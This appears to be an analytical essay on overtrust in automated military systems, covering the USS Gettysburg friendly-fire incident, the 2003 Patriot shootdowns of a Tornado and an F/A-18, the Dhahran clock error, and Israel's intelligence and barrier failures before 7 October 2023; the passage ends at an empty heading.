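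The Super Hornets appeared on Gettysburg's screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Several systems that could have corrected this were faulty or unavailable:

- The ship's IFF equipment had been failing on and off. It sometimes showed out-of-date replies or failed to match them with the radar tracks.
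- Link 16, a data network that carries the positions of friendly forces, had dropped out many times in the preceding days and hours.
- The crew had reduced the coverage of Gettysburg's main radar so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before they fired.
- A radar plane overhead had trouble with its own radar.

Several of Gettysburg's operators told investigators that the ship's IFF equipment often failed, and Air Force Times reports that the carrier group had left the problems largely unaddressed. But The Washington Times reports that the crew in the ship's operations room changed shifts while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know the IFF was malfunctioning.

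Bayes' rule shows why this mattered. Suppose an enemy missile never gives a friendly reply. If the equipment fails to identify a friendly jet once in a hundred times, a missing reply multiplies the odds that the track is hostile by 100. If it fails once in three times, a missing reply multiplies them by only three. These failure rates are illustrative, but an operator who thinks faulty equipment is working will greatly overestimate the odds that a track with no reply is hostile.

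Gettysburg's crew had also practised little with the rest of the group. The ship had rejoined it only three or four days earlier and had spent seven of the previous 45 days with it. Nobody from Gettysburg helped plan that day's strikes. A jet coming in to land flies towards the carrier, as an attacking missile would, so an air-defence crew needs to know when to expect its own aircraft and by what route.

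Gettysburg did not stop firing in time, despite warnings that it was shooting at friendly jets. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and reports of possible friendly fire were spreading while the ship could still shoot. TWZ reports that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and that the carrier and the cruiser gave the pilots conflicting information.

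### What the Navy concluded about Gettysburg's captain

The investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", and wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had lost track of the situation, that his team could not help him recover, and that people at several levels could have prevented the shots. The information "available" to him evidently included facts he could have obtained but didn't have in mind. They held that he had the ability to understand and reduce both the equipment faults and his crew's lack of proficiency. He left the ship a little over a month later, but The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour, so his departure does not show that the Navy punished him.

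U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official summary, attributes the mistake to too little training together, a lack of cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not step in firmly enough when something was going wrong. The summary does not mention the faulty IFF or Link 16, but Navy officers told reporters on the day of its release that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown. Someone who read only the summary would think that only the people had failed, which is the pattern Ding criticises in the Vincennes inquiry.

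Overtrust explains the Gettysburg case better than it explains Vincennes. If the operators on duty had known how unreliable their IFF was, they would have had good reason to check with the carrier before treating an unknown track as a missile. Nobody had told them about the fault, so their overtrust was a result of poor communication. The earlier attacks that night also made it easy to believe that the track was a cruise missile.

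### Why a single rule would not have saved both aircraft

Vincennes's computers had the right altitude and code, but the crew gave their captain the wrong ones. On Gettysburg, the displays failed to show that the jets were friendly, though people on the carrier and in the air knew they were. Telling officers to believe the system over their colleagues might have saved the airliner, but it would have made Gettysburg's crew even surer that the tracks were unknown. Telling them to believe their colleagues would not have helped on Vincennes, where Lustig did believe them, and would have helped on Gettysburg only if someone who knew about the jets had reached the crew.

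Both captains personally decided to fire, so keeping a human in charge of the weapon did not prevent either mistake. Each needed somebody to check the identification against a second source. On Vincennes that meant reading the altitude on a console, and on Gettysburg it meant calling the carrier. Crowe recommended something similar in 1988. He wrote that a senior air-defence officer should confirm important reports, especially any that changed the crew's understanding of the situation just as the captain was about to fire. Reading a console takes seconds, but if the track really is a missile, the crew may not have time for a call over a crowded radio circuit.

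## The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

Sailors on Aegis ships did much of the work of identifying aircraft, but the US Army trained its Patriot missile crews to leave more of that work to the computer. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot crews also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, so their trust in the system was partly justified.

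### How Patriot earned its reputation in 1991

In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews fired at Scuds, crude ballistic missiles that Iraq launched at Saudi Arabia and Israel. According to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003), the US Army first claimed to have intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds, or about 96%. Over the following year it lowered its estimate to 79% for Saudi Arabia and 40% for Israel. Slate reports that Congress's auditors credited Patriot with destroying only 9% of the Scuds its crews engaged, and that the Israeli military put the figure at 2%.

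The argument over how well Patriot performed in the 1991 Gulf War went on for years. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed two official Army studies and an analysis by two MIT scientists. One of the two, Theodore Postol, had told Congress in 1992 that optical evidence suggested a high miss rate. Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between intercepting a missile and destroying it, since an interceptor can hit a Scud's body and leave the warhead to fall and explode. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, noted that the Scuds of 1991 broke up in flight. This probably made it harder to hit the warhead and to tell afterwards whether it had been hit.

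The high figure came first, and it suited the Army. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army's research laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army left the 1991 war "very full of itself" and slid from self-congratulation into complacency. He mentions anecdotal reports from 1991 of crews who nearly fired at friendly aircraft because the system had misidentified them. After the war, he says, the Army reduced both the experience and the training of its Patriot crews.

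### The clock error at Dhahran

A failure in 1991 should have made the Army less confident in the Patriot. On 25 February a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery defending the nearby air base never fired at it. According to the General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the battery failed because of the way the system's computer calculated time.

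Once the radar has detected a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be a moment later and looks for it only in that part of the sky, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the computer then converted into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals. The computer could hold only 24 binary digits, so it lost about 0.000000095 seconds on every tenth it counted. Over 100 hours, the error became noticeable:

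100 hours = 3,600,000 tenths of a second

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shift in the range gate equals the clock error multiplied by the missile's speed. The auditors' figure of 687 metres implies a Scud flying at about 2,000 metres a second. At the speed they give elsewhere, 3,750 miles an hour, the shift would be about 575 metres. The battery would have missed the Scud at either speed. Patriot officials said the system could not track a target once the range gate had shifted by 50%, which would happen after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its error was about five times the limit.

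On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot project office learned from Israeli data that the range gate shifted by 20% after eight hours. Israeli crews recorded their systems' data, but American commanders had chosen not to because they feared the recorders might shut Patriot down. The office released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later it warned crews about "very long run times", but did not specify a limit because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to matter. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

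Nobody had told the crew that Patriot stopped tracking Scuds after running for 20 hours. If they had known, they would surely have restarted it, so their mistake was more like the 737 Max pilots' than a case of overtrust. *Machine Failing* attributes the failure to a disconnect between the contractors who wrote the software and the soldiers who used it. The project office also had the data to work out how long a battery could safely run, but did not do so.

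### How the Army came to favour automatic mode

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly. Hawley's early studies suggested that automatic mode was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it was unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the mode.

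The Army turned to automatic mode because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an engagement. Patriot crews used it against Scuds in 1991. By 2002 Army guidance had made it the default, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Hawley had argued against this in 1992, in the first version of *The Human Side of Automation*, but he "got nowhere". After the 2003 shootdowns, a senior member of the Army's investigating team told him that he had predicted everything that happened. That is probably too generous, since Hawley himself says that researchers in his field can predict what kinds of error people will make with automation but are very poor at predicting when or how often.

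### The Tornado and the anti-radiation missile

A Patriot missile destroyed an RAF Tornado at 02:48 on 23 March 2003 as it returned to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. The pilot and navigator, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died.

Patriot's computer had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, but crews could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. Under these rules, the computer's label allowed the crew to fire at an aircraft they otherwise had no reason to shoot at.

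The software assigns such labels by checking whether a track's behaviour falls within set limits. The Register's *'System error' downed RAF Tornado* (2004) quotes a British minister who listed Patriot's "wide classification criteria" among the causes. Wide limits make the system less likely to miss a real missile, but more likely to label an aircraft as one. A jet returning to a base near the radar may fly straight towards it for a time, much as a missile would.

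IFF or information from the rest of the force might also have corrected the label. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power, although it seemed to its crew to be working. It also reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode" because of its communications suite. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was operating apart from other units, not that the computer fired by itself. The Defense Science Board found that the links between Patriot, radar planes and Aegis ships were weak throughout the force, and wrote that a battery could be "very much alone".

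A person probably approved the shot at the Tornado. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology study says that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Hawley places the batteries in the F/A-18 case in automatic mode, so the Tornado is more likely to be one of those incidents. The British inquiry, quoted in *Machine Failing*, said that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives them under ten seconds. The two figures may count from different moments, such as when the track appeared and when the computer labelled it a threat. In ten seconds the crew could have read the label and acted on it, but done little to check it.

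American and British officials stressed different causes. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's failed IFF transponder. Caplin (2004), the British minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British report also listed the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and the crew's training. The British explanation is more convincing because the failed transponder explains why the battery lacked proof that the aircraft was friendly, but not why the computer classified it as a missile.

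### The F/A-18 and the missile that did not exist

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had Patriot batteries put their launchers in standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Commanders apparently wanted a chance to look again before the system fired.

*Machine Failing* says that pilots also feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt.

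About a week later, the system identified a track as a ballistic missile. Hawley says the track was false and that investigators later traced it to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* explains that when Patriot radars were close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles.

The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he wanted only to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired at the track. Hawley thinks the director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

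The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target and destroys the target by hitting it. The seeker found no ballistic missile but did find an F/A-18 in the same part of the sky. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the pilot who died as Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley doubts the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

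According to other summaries, including Hawley's own from 2007, Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In his later account, the crew fired at a target that didn't exist and the interceptor hit the F/A-18 by chance. If that is right, software that was better at telling aircraft from missiles might not have saved White. Hawley did not witness the event, but his team read the inquiry documents and interviewed people who knew the system.

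An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and showed hindsight bias. The arrangement of the controls supports his view. Commanders were using standby as a safety catch, so an order to get ready was also an order to fire. The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It keeps the launchers ready but requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement.

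The immediate response went much further, and within two weeks a force that had trusted Patriot too much could hardly use it. The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask. Hawley says this in effect removed Patriot from combat, and that luckily Iraq launched no more missiles that the crews needed to stop.

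### Two wrong shots out of eleven

Nine of the 11 US Patriot engagements in the war were against ballistic missiles. The other two hit friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. *Machine Failing* puts the figure at 25%, or three out of 12, because it includes the F-16 incident. The Patriot crew did not fire in that incident, so 18% is the better measure of how often Patriot units fired at the wrong target.

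But the figure is very uncertain because it rests on only 11 engagements. If they are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 52%. The figure also doesn't measure the danger to any one flight. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft per 20,500 sorties. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine ballistic missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the nine missiles caused any damage, and the board called Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success".

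The board also noted that there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. This imbalance makes a threat label much less trustworthy than the system's accuracy suggests. Suppose Patriot correctly classified all nine missiles but labelled one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile. It would produce about 41 false missile labels and nine true ones, so 82% of its missile labels would be wrong, even though it classified 99.9% of friendly flights correctly. If it mislabelled only one flight in 10,000, about 31% of its missile labels would still be wrong.

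The board thought a largely automatic system, with operators trained to trust its software, would suit a heavy missile attack. In such an attack, most of the system's labels would be right, and a crew that stopped to question each one might be overwhelmed. In 2003 many friendly aircraft were flying, which made this reliance on the software dangerous.

### What the investigators blamed

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls: the military's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment worked very poorly, different air defence systems shared too little information, and Patriot's displays, software and operating rules did not suit the war. The first two were not limited to Patriot. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed the IFF fault, which had appeared in many training exercises. It recommended giving operators more control and setting up safe corridors for returning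 aircraft.

Hawley's study began with an email from Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence centre. Vane asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team found that much of the problem began years before the war. Designers had automated functions without working out what work this left to the operators or whether people could do it. As engineers added automation, operators gradually became supervisors of a computer, but the Army went on training them much as before.

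Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misidentified tracks, and *Machine Failing* adds that they had revealed the risk of confusing aircraft with anti-radiation missiles. Training did not cover these errors. Instead, crews absorbed a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". They practised what the Army's board of inquiry called "rote drills", and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. The board concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

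*Machine Failing* puts more weight on how the Army and its contractor, Raytheon, developed the software. It argues that even experienced operators would have had little time or information with which to overrule the system. Hawley also criticises the development process, but he thinks a more expert crew could have refused to fire.

### Does an undertrained crew make a system fully automatic?

Hawley's best-known claim is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". In 2011 he had written more cautiously that poor training and extensive automation "can result" in one. Taken literally, the later version would mean that an undertrained crew will approve every shot the computer recommends, so semi-automatic mode gives no more protection than automatic mode.

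If a person did approve the shot, the Tornado case fits this prediction, but one approval can't show that crews approved everything. The count of 11 engagements leaves out any false labels that crews noticed and rejected, so nobody can use it to calculate how often they accepted the computer's mistakes. Even Skitka's students rejected about a third of their aid's wrong instructions.

Unlike those students, the crew that shot down the Tornado had no reliable gauges to check. The system had labelled the aircraft a missile and received no friendly reply, and the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. An expert crew would have had the same gaps, but might have known that IFF often failed and that Patriot had mistaken aircraft for anti-radiation missiles in tests. That would have given them reason to doubt the label, though they would still have had to weigh that doubt against the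 risk that a real missile was about to hit them. Overtrust probably contributed to the Tornado's loss, but it is uncertain whether better knowledge of the system would have stopped the shot.

The F/A-18 case does not test the claim, because the batteries were in automatic mode. Training still mattered, because the tactical director needed to know what his order would do, and he could not have learned that from a correct estimate of how often Patriot produced false tracks. The main failures were poor design and training, but the Army's heavy reliance on automatic mode made them so dangerous.

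Hawley found more support for his view when he observed a test unit in 2005 and 2006. The unit used upgraded Patriot software, but its training fell short of its goals, and simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", so the new software alone did not solve the problem. The test had no well-trained crew for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the inadequate training contributed.

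In 2017 Hawley wrote that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon. He thinks humans are very poor at watching for rare failures and stepping in when one occurs. If he is right, training can reduce the problem but not remove it. The evidence supports a weaker version of his claim, that a crew's approval adds little protection if the crew lacks the knowledge, information or time to refuse.

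### Why the Navy's approach is only a partial answer

On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors help identify a track, and can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A Patriot battery relied on two people in a van. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology study contrasts the Navy's preference for leaving decisions to people with the Army's preference for leaving them to the system. After 2003 the Army moved closer to the Navy's approach. It tested a new coordination centre at battalion headquarters, which Hawley compares to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser.

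Involving more people in a decision can bring in more information, but they can also pass on more mistakes, as the crew of Vincennes did when they reported that a climbing airliner was descending. Two or three accidents in each service are too few to show which approach is safer. The services also had different tasks. Patriot's main job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, and people would not have had time to manage each of those engagements by hand.

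One possible compromise is to let the computer handle ballistic missiles and have people identify anything that might be an aircraft. This could have helped the Tornado, if the Patriot crew had treated every supposed anti-radiation missile as a possible aircraft. It would not have saved the F/A-18, because the false track looked like a ballistic missile from the start. Crews would also need a way to confirm that a missile exists, such as a second radar unaffected by the same interference.

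### The F-15Es lost over Kuwait in 2026

In March 2026 the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait, where the Tornado had crashed in 2003. Later reports said that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had shot them down. Early accounts had attributed the losses to air defences, which made it seem that an automated system had again mistaken friendly aircraft for enemy ones.

The later version rests on those reports rather than an official finding, and even the first included little about automation. "Air defences" can mean a battery in automatic mode or a crew that identifies and engages a target by hand. A fighter pilot may rely on radar, IFF, a controller's instructions or his own eyes, so a machine could have misled him too. Britain published its findings on the Tornado, which listed several causes, almost 14 months after the shootdown. Calling the F-15E losses a failure of automation would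 require knowing who fired and why they thought the aircraft were hostile.

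## The Gaza border before 7 October 2023: the barrier, the assumptions and the missed warnings

Unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, who had seconds to judge a label on a screen, the Israeli army had years to decide how far it could rely on the barrier around the Gaza Strip. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that had ruled Gaza since 2007, broke through the barrier. The attackers killed 1,200 people and took 251 hostage, according to the Israeli figures in Krämer's *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks* (2025). The army had a copy of the attack plan, and it had posted fewer soldiers on the border because it trusted the barrier.

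### What each part of the defence was meant to stop

Israel built its first fence around Gaza in 1971. New Lines Magazine's *How Changes in the Israeli Military Led to the Failure* describes how later governments added cameras and sensors in the 1990s, and armed posts and remote-controlled guns when Israel withdrew from the Strip in 2005. The defence ministry completed the final version in 2021 for about $1.1 billion. It ran for about 65 kilometres and included a concrete wall deep underground.

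| Part | Purpose | What it needed in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Underground wall with sensors | Block tunnels and detect digging | Attackers who tried to come from below |
| Steel fence | Delay people on foot | Soldiers close enough to arrive before the attackers got through |
| Cameras, radars and balloons | Show people approaching the fence | Observers, and working communications links |
| Remote-controlled machine guns | Stop people near the fence without exposing soldiers | An operator, and working communications links |
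| Iron Dome interceptors | Shoot down rockets | Enough interceptors for the number of rockets |

The cameras and the fence only gave soldiers time to arrive, so the barrier could help a small force guard a long border but could not replace the soldiers.

The underground wall seems to have worked against tunnels. After an 11-day war in May 2021, the army publicly concluded that the wall had reduced infiltration to a minimum, Krämer reports. But the army's own inquiries later found that the barrier had pushed Hamas to look for ways to invade without tunnels, according to Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*. The army was measuring its success against a method that Hamas was giving up, and that success was no evidence that it could stop an assault above ground.

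In the year before the attack, Hamas improved its ability to launch heavy rocket barrages and explosive drones at observation systems and posts near the border, and to breach the barrier. A review by the retired general Sami Turgeman listed these changes among the early warning signs the army did not fully address, according to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*.

### Iron Dome and the tolerable threat

Iron Dome's radar tracks each rocket while its computer calculates where the rocket will land. The system fires only at rockets heading for a populated area or an important site, and the army leaves the others out of its figures:

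interception rate = rockets intercepted ÷ rockets the system tried to intercept

Iron Dome's interception rate excludes rockets heading for open ground. If 600 of 1,000 rockets are heading for open ground and Iron Dome stops 360 of the other 400, its rate is 90%, although it has stopped only 36% of all the rockets and 40 have still hit their targets. The Israeli army has usually reported a rate of about 90%, including for the war of May 2021, when militants fired more than 4,000 rockets. Theodore Postol, who had disputed Patriot's record in 1991, argued in 2014 that Iron Dome was destroying far fewer warheads than the army claimed. Israel's low casualties are some evidence against his claim, but sirens and shelters also save lives.

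Some critics argue that this success made the threat from Gaza seem tolerable. If rockets kill few people, a government is under less pressure to invade or negotiate. New Lines Magazine extends the argument to the whole system, saying that technology let politicians avoid a political settlement. The 2021 war offers some support for this. The army's inquiries found that the war encouraged Hamas, which gained support in the region while Israel held back from a major ground operation. They also found that Israeli leaders came out of the war thinking Hamas wanted calm.

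However, Iron Dome only gave the government a choice about whether to invade, and the government still made the decision. According to Ynet, senior officers testified that the General Staff still saw Hamas's estimated 15,000 rockets as the main threat from Gaza and devoted most intelligence resources to them. The generals neglected the threat of a ground assault, and a more accurate figure for Iron Dome's performance would not have corrected that mistake.

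### A deterred enemy and a worst case of 70 men

Israeli intelligence believed that Hamas feared Israel's response too much to start a large war. This belief lasted through the terms of three chiefs of staff, according to preliminary findings in Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس*. Officers ranked Hamas below Iran and the Lebanese group Hezbollah, and assumed they would get some warning before it started a war. Six days before the attack, Tzachi Hanegbi, the head of Israel's National Security Council, called Hamas "very, very cautious". The army's inquiry found that nobody had discussed "what if we're wrong?"

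This belief also limited the size of the attack that officers prepared for. Southern Command, which was responsible for the Gaza front, put the worst case at about 70 attackers crossing at two places. Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan* calls this scenario "Parash Pleshet". Testimony to a later inquiry described a more demanding scenario, with six to eight crossing points but only several dozen attackers. About 5,000 people crossed on 7 October, roughly 70 times the worst case. The journalist Amos Harel puts the number of crossing points at more than 100.

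### Jericho Wall

"Jericho Wall" was the Israeli army's name for a Hamas plan to overrun the Gaza Division, the force that guarded the border, and to attack the towns and bases behind it. The army learned of it in stages:

- In 2016 and 2017, intelligence arrived about a plan to break through the division's defences.
- In 2018, analysts obtained an early, mostly conceptual version. Ynet reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu heard of the plan that year.
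- In May 2022, military intelligence obtained a detailed operational version.
- In July 2022, Yaron Finkelman, then head of the army's Operations Division, ordered preparations for a war based on the plan. Nobody acted on the order.
- In November 2022, a Southern Command document of about 60 pages gave one page to a large attack above ground, and called it a "raid".

Most senior officers who discussed the plan saw it as a guide to the forces Hamas wanted to build, not as something it was about to carry out. They kept this view even though Hamas fighters practised capturing towns and bases in exercises. The army also considered the plan unrealistic, according to Fabian in *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF’s handling of intel*.

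Israeli analysts had some reason to doubt that Hamas would carry out its attack plan. Raad Saad, the Hamas commander who drew it up, opposed using it because he expected Israel to respond by devastating Gaza and destroying Hamas. Gaza's leader, Yahya Sinwar, and the military chief, Mohammed Deif, removed him from his post. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had similarly dismissed a war minister before the 1973 war. In both cases, Israeli analysts reasoned like a senior official on the other side who had been overruled.

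Knowledge of the plan was also poorly shared within the army. Some officers who read it in 2022 did not know that Israel had found its core four years earlier, so they could assume it was a new and untested idea rather than one Hamas had been developing for years. People familiar with the later inquiry told Ynet that Southern Command might have requested and received more troops if its senior commanders had known this. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, said he first heard of Jericho Wall after the war had begun, although he had previously headed military intelligence and Southern Command.

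Two or three non-commissioned officers in military intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. One of them, known publicly only as "Vav", served in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. Senior intelligence officers dismissed her warnings, and in October 2026 the army gave her a certificate of appreciation (Fabian, *At conference 3 years on from Oct. 7*).

The army made one formal attempt to challenge its assumptions. In the weeks before the attack, it set up "red teams", groups whose job is to argue against the accepted view. At the end of September they reported that Sinwar was being pragmatic and did not want an escalation. Further conclusions were due in November. A red team that gets the same intelligence and interpretations as everyone else can easily reach the same conclusion.

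### What the field observers saw

The field observers were mostly young women who watched the border through the cameras. Former observers have told journalists that they reported Hamas fighters training near the fence, and that their superiors played down the reports. The Turgeman committee accepted that the observers had identified signs of enemy activity well before the war, according to Israel National News.

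Hamas trained often, so commanders who expected no invasion could take such reports as signs of routine exercises. In the summer of 2023, Hamas organised violent protests along the fence on Fridays. At the time they looked like more of a familiar pressure campaign, but the army later concluded that they had provided cover for planting explosives along the barrier.

As in 1973, the sensors gave accurate signs and senior officers explained them away, so automation bias does not describe this failure well. If commanders had trusted their sensors more, they might have been better prepared. The difference in rank between the senior officers who interpreted the signs and the low-ranking observers who reported them probably made the failure worse, as it did for Vav.

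### Fewer soldiers behind a better fence

According to Zitun's account of the army's findings, confidence in the barrier led the army to reduce its deployment along the border. Colonel Yehuda Vach had warned in an army journal in 2019 that the fence "creates an illusion". New Lines Magazine reports that the authorities also disarmed local security teams near the border, which removed a second line of defence that did not depend on cameras.

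On the night before the attack, the Gaza Division had 671 soldiers stationed for the Simchat Torah holiday, according to Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. That was enough for about ten per kilometre of barrier. It was also almost ten times the 70 attackers of the worst case, but on the day there were more than seven attackers for each soldier.

There were so few soldiers on the border partly because of the barrier, but also because it was a holiday weekend and the army had commitments elsewhere. According to New Lines Magazine, the army had moved three battalions from the Gaza border to the West Bank a few days before the attack to protect settlers' holiday celebrations. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers, so three would have more than doubled the force. The claim that three battalions were moved comes from a critic of the army, not from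 an inquiry, and how much they would have helped also depends on where they had been stationed and whether the soldiers were awake when the attack began.

The army had also neglected the dawn alert, in which soldiers at every post get up before first light and man their positions. Doron Avital, a former commander of an elite reconnaissance unit, criticises this neglect in *‘Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness’* (Lappin, 2025). Hamas attacked around dawn, at 06:29. A dawn alert does not depend on predicting an attack, so it still protects a post when intelligence is wrong and sensors give no warning.

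### The night of 6 to 7 October

Friday 6 October was unusually quiet after the summer's protests, and one intelligence officer had nothing to write in his daily report. Although a group preparing a surprise attack would also want a quiet border, some commanders used the lull to leave the area. Others had brought their children to the base for the holiday.

That night military intelligence and Southern Command received at least five warning signs. Dozens of SIM cards became active in Gaza, and there were suspicious movements in Hamas's rocket units. Zitun adds that Hamas fighters were disappearing into tunnels. Ynet describes the other signs only as unclear.

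| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 21:30 | Military intelligence and the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, first notice unusual activity |
| 02:30 | A Shin Bet officer telephones Shlomi Binder, who now heads the Operations Division, and Binder orders two drones to search the area |
| 03:00 | Finkelman, now head of Southern Command, discusses the signs in a telephone assessment |
| 06:29 | Hamas attacks |
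| 07:30 | The time Binder had set for a small assessment meeting |
| 08:30 | The time he had set for a meeting of the General Staff |

One of Binder's drones malfunctioned and the other took off too late. The reports that reached him did not sound urgent, and he compared them with the scenario of 70 attackers because nobody had ever briefed him on Jericho Wall.

Halevi, Finkelman and Oded Basiuk, who headed the Operations Directorate, made most of the night's assessments on their own. The head of military intelligence, Aharon Haliva, knew of the signs but did not take part. According to a press report carried by Israel National News, he had rejected a request for an assessment meeting after the SIM cards became active. Nobody briefed the air force commander. Halevi and Finkelman decided not to raise the soldiers' alert level, and Southern Command planned to increase aerial surveillance the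 next day.

They had an innocent explanation for each sign. Similar signs had appeared in earlier weeks, months and years without an attack. Leaks from a recent cabinet meeting had also suggested that Israel might assassinate Hamas leaders, so Hamas could have been preparing to defend itself. Other signs that night seemed reassuring. In July 2022 Finkelman had concluded that Hamas could surprise Israel only if it disguised an attack as an exercise, or if Israel mistook its preparations for fear of an Israeli strike. According to the journalist Ronen Bergman, Finkelman made both assumptions in the 03:00 call.

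Because officers explained the signs one at a time, they missed how much the signs meant together. Suppose a commander puts the chance of an attack that night at 1 in 1,000, and each sign is three times as likely before an attack as on an ordinary night. One sign raises his estimate only to about 0.3%. Five independent signs multiply the odds by 243 (3⁵) and raise it to about 20%. The figure would be lower if fear of assassination could have produced all five signs at once, because they would not then be independent. Someone had to compare the signs to judge whether they shared a cause, but several of the officers involved had seen only some of them. The army's investigators thought that a single authority with all the information would probably have raised the alarm.

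### Protecting the source

Officers also withheld the warnings from soldiers on the border to protect intelligence sources. Hamas watched Israeli troop movements, and a sudden alert might have shown it that Israel had detected its preparations. Hamas could then have changed its phones or methods, and Israel would have lost those sources for the next crisis.

Whether an alert is worth losing a source depends on the harm it might prevent. Suppose losing the source would do a tenth as much harm as a raid by 70 men, and an alert would prevent all the harm from the raid. The alert is then worthwhile if the chance of a raid is above 10%. If the attack could be 70 times as large and do 70 times the harm, the alert is worthwhile if the chance is above about 0.14%. The commanders' low estimate of the worst case therefore made an attack seem less likely and also made staying silent seem less risky.

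The army's investigators concluded that the troops could have been readier without exposing any intelligence source. One way would have been a dawn alert every day, because Hamas could not have inferred anything about Israel's intelligence from a routine.

Binder has argued that even a full meeting that night "would not have changed the outcome". He may be right about the meeting, since its members would have held the same assumptions. But the investigators thought an alert might at least have disrupted the invasion, and the Turgeman committee found that the air force and navy could have responded faster if they had been alerted earlier.

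### What the inquiries blamed

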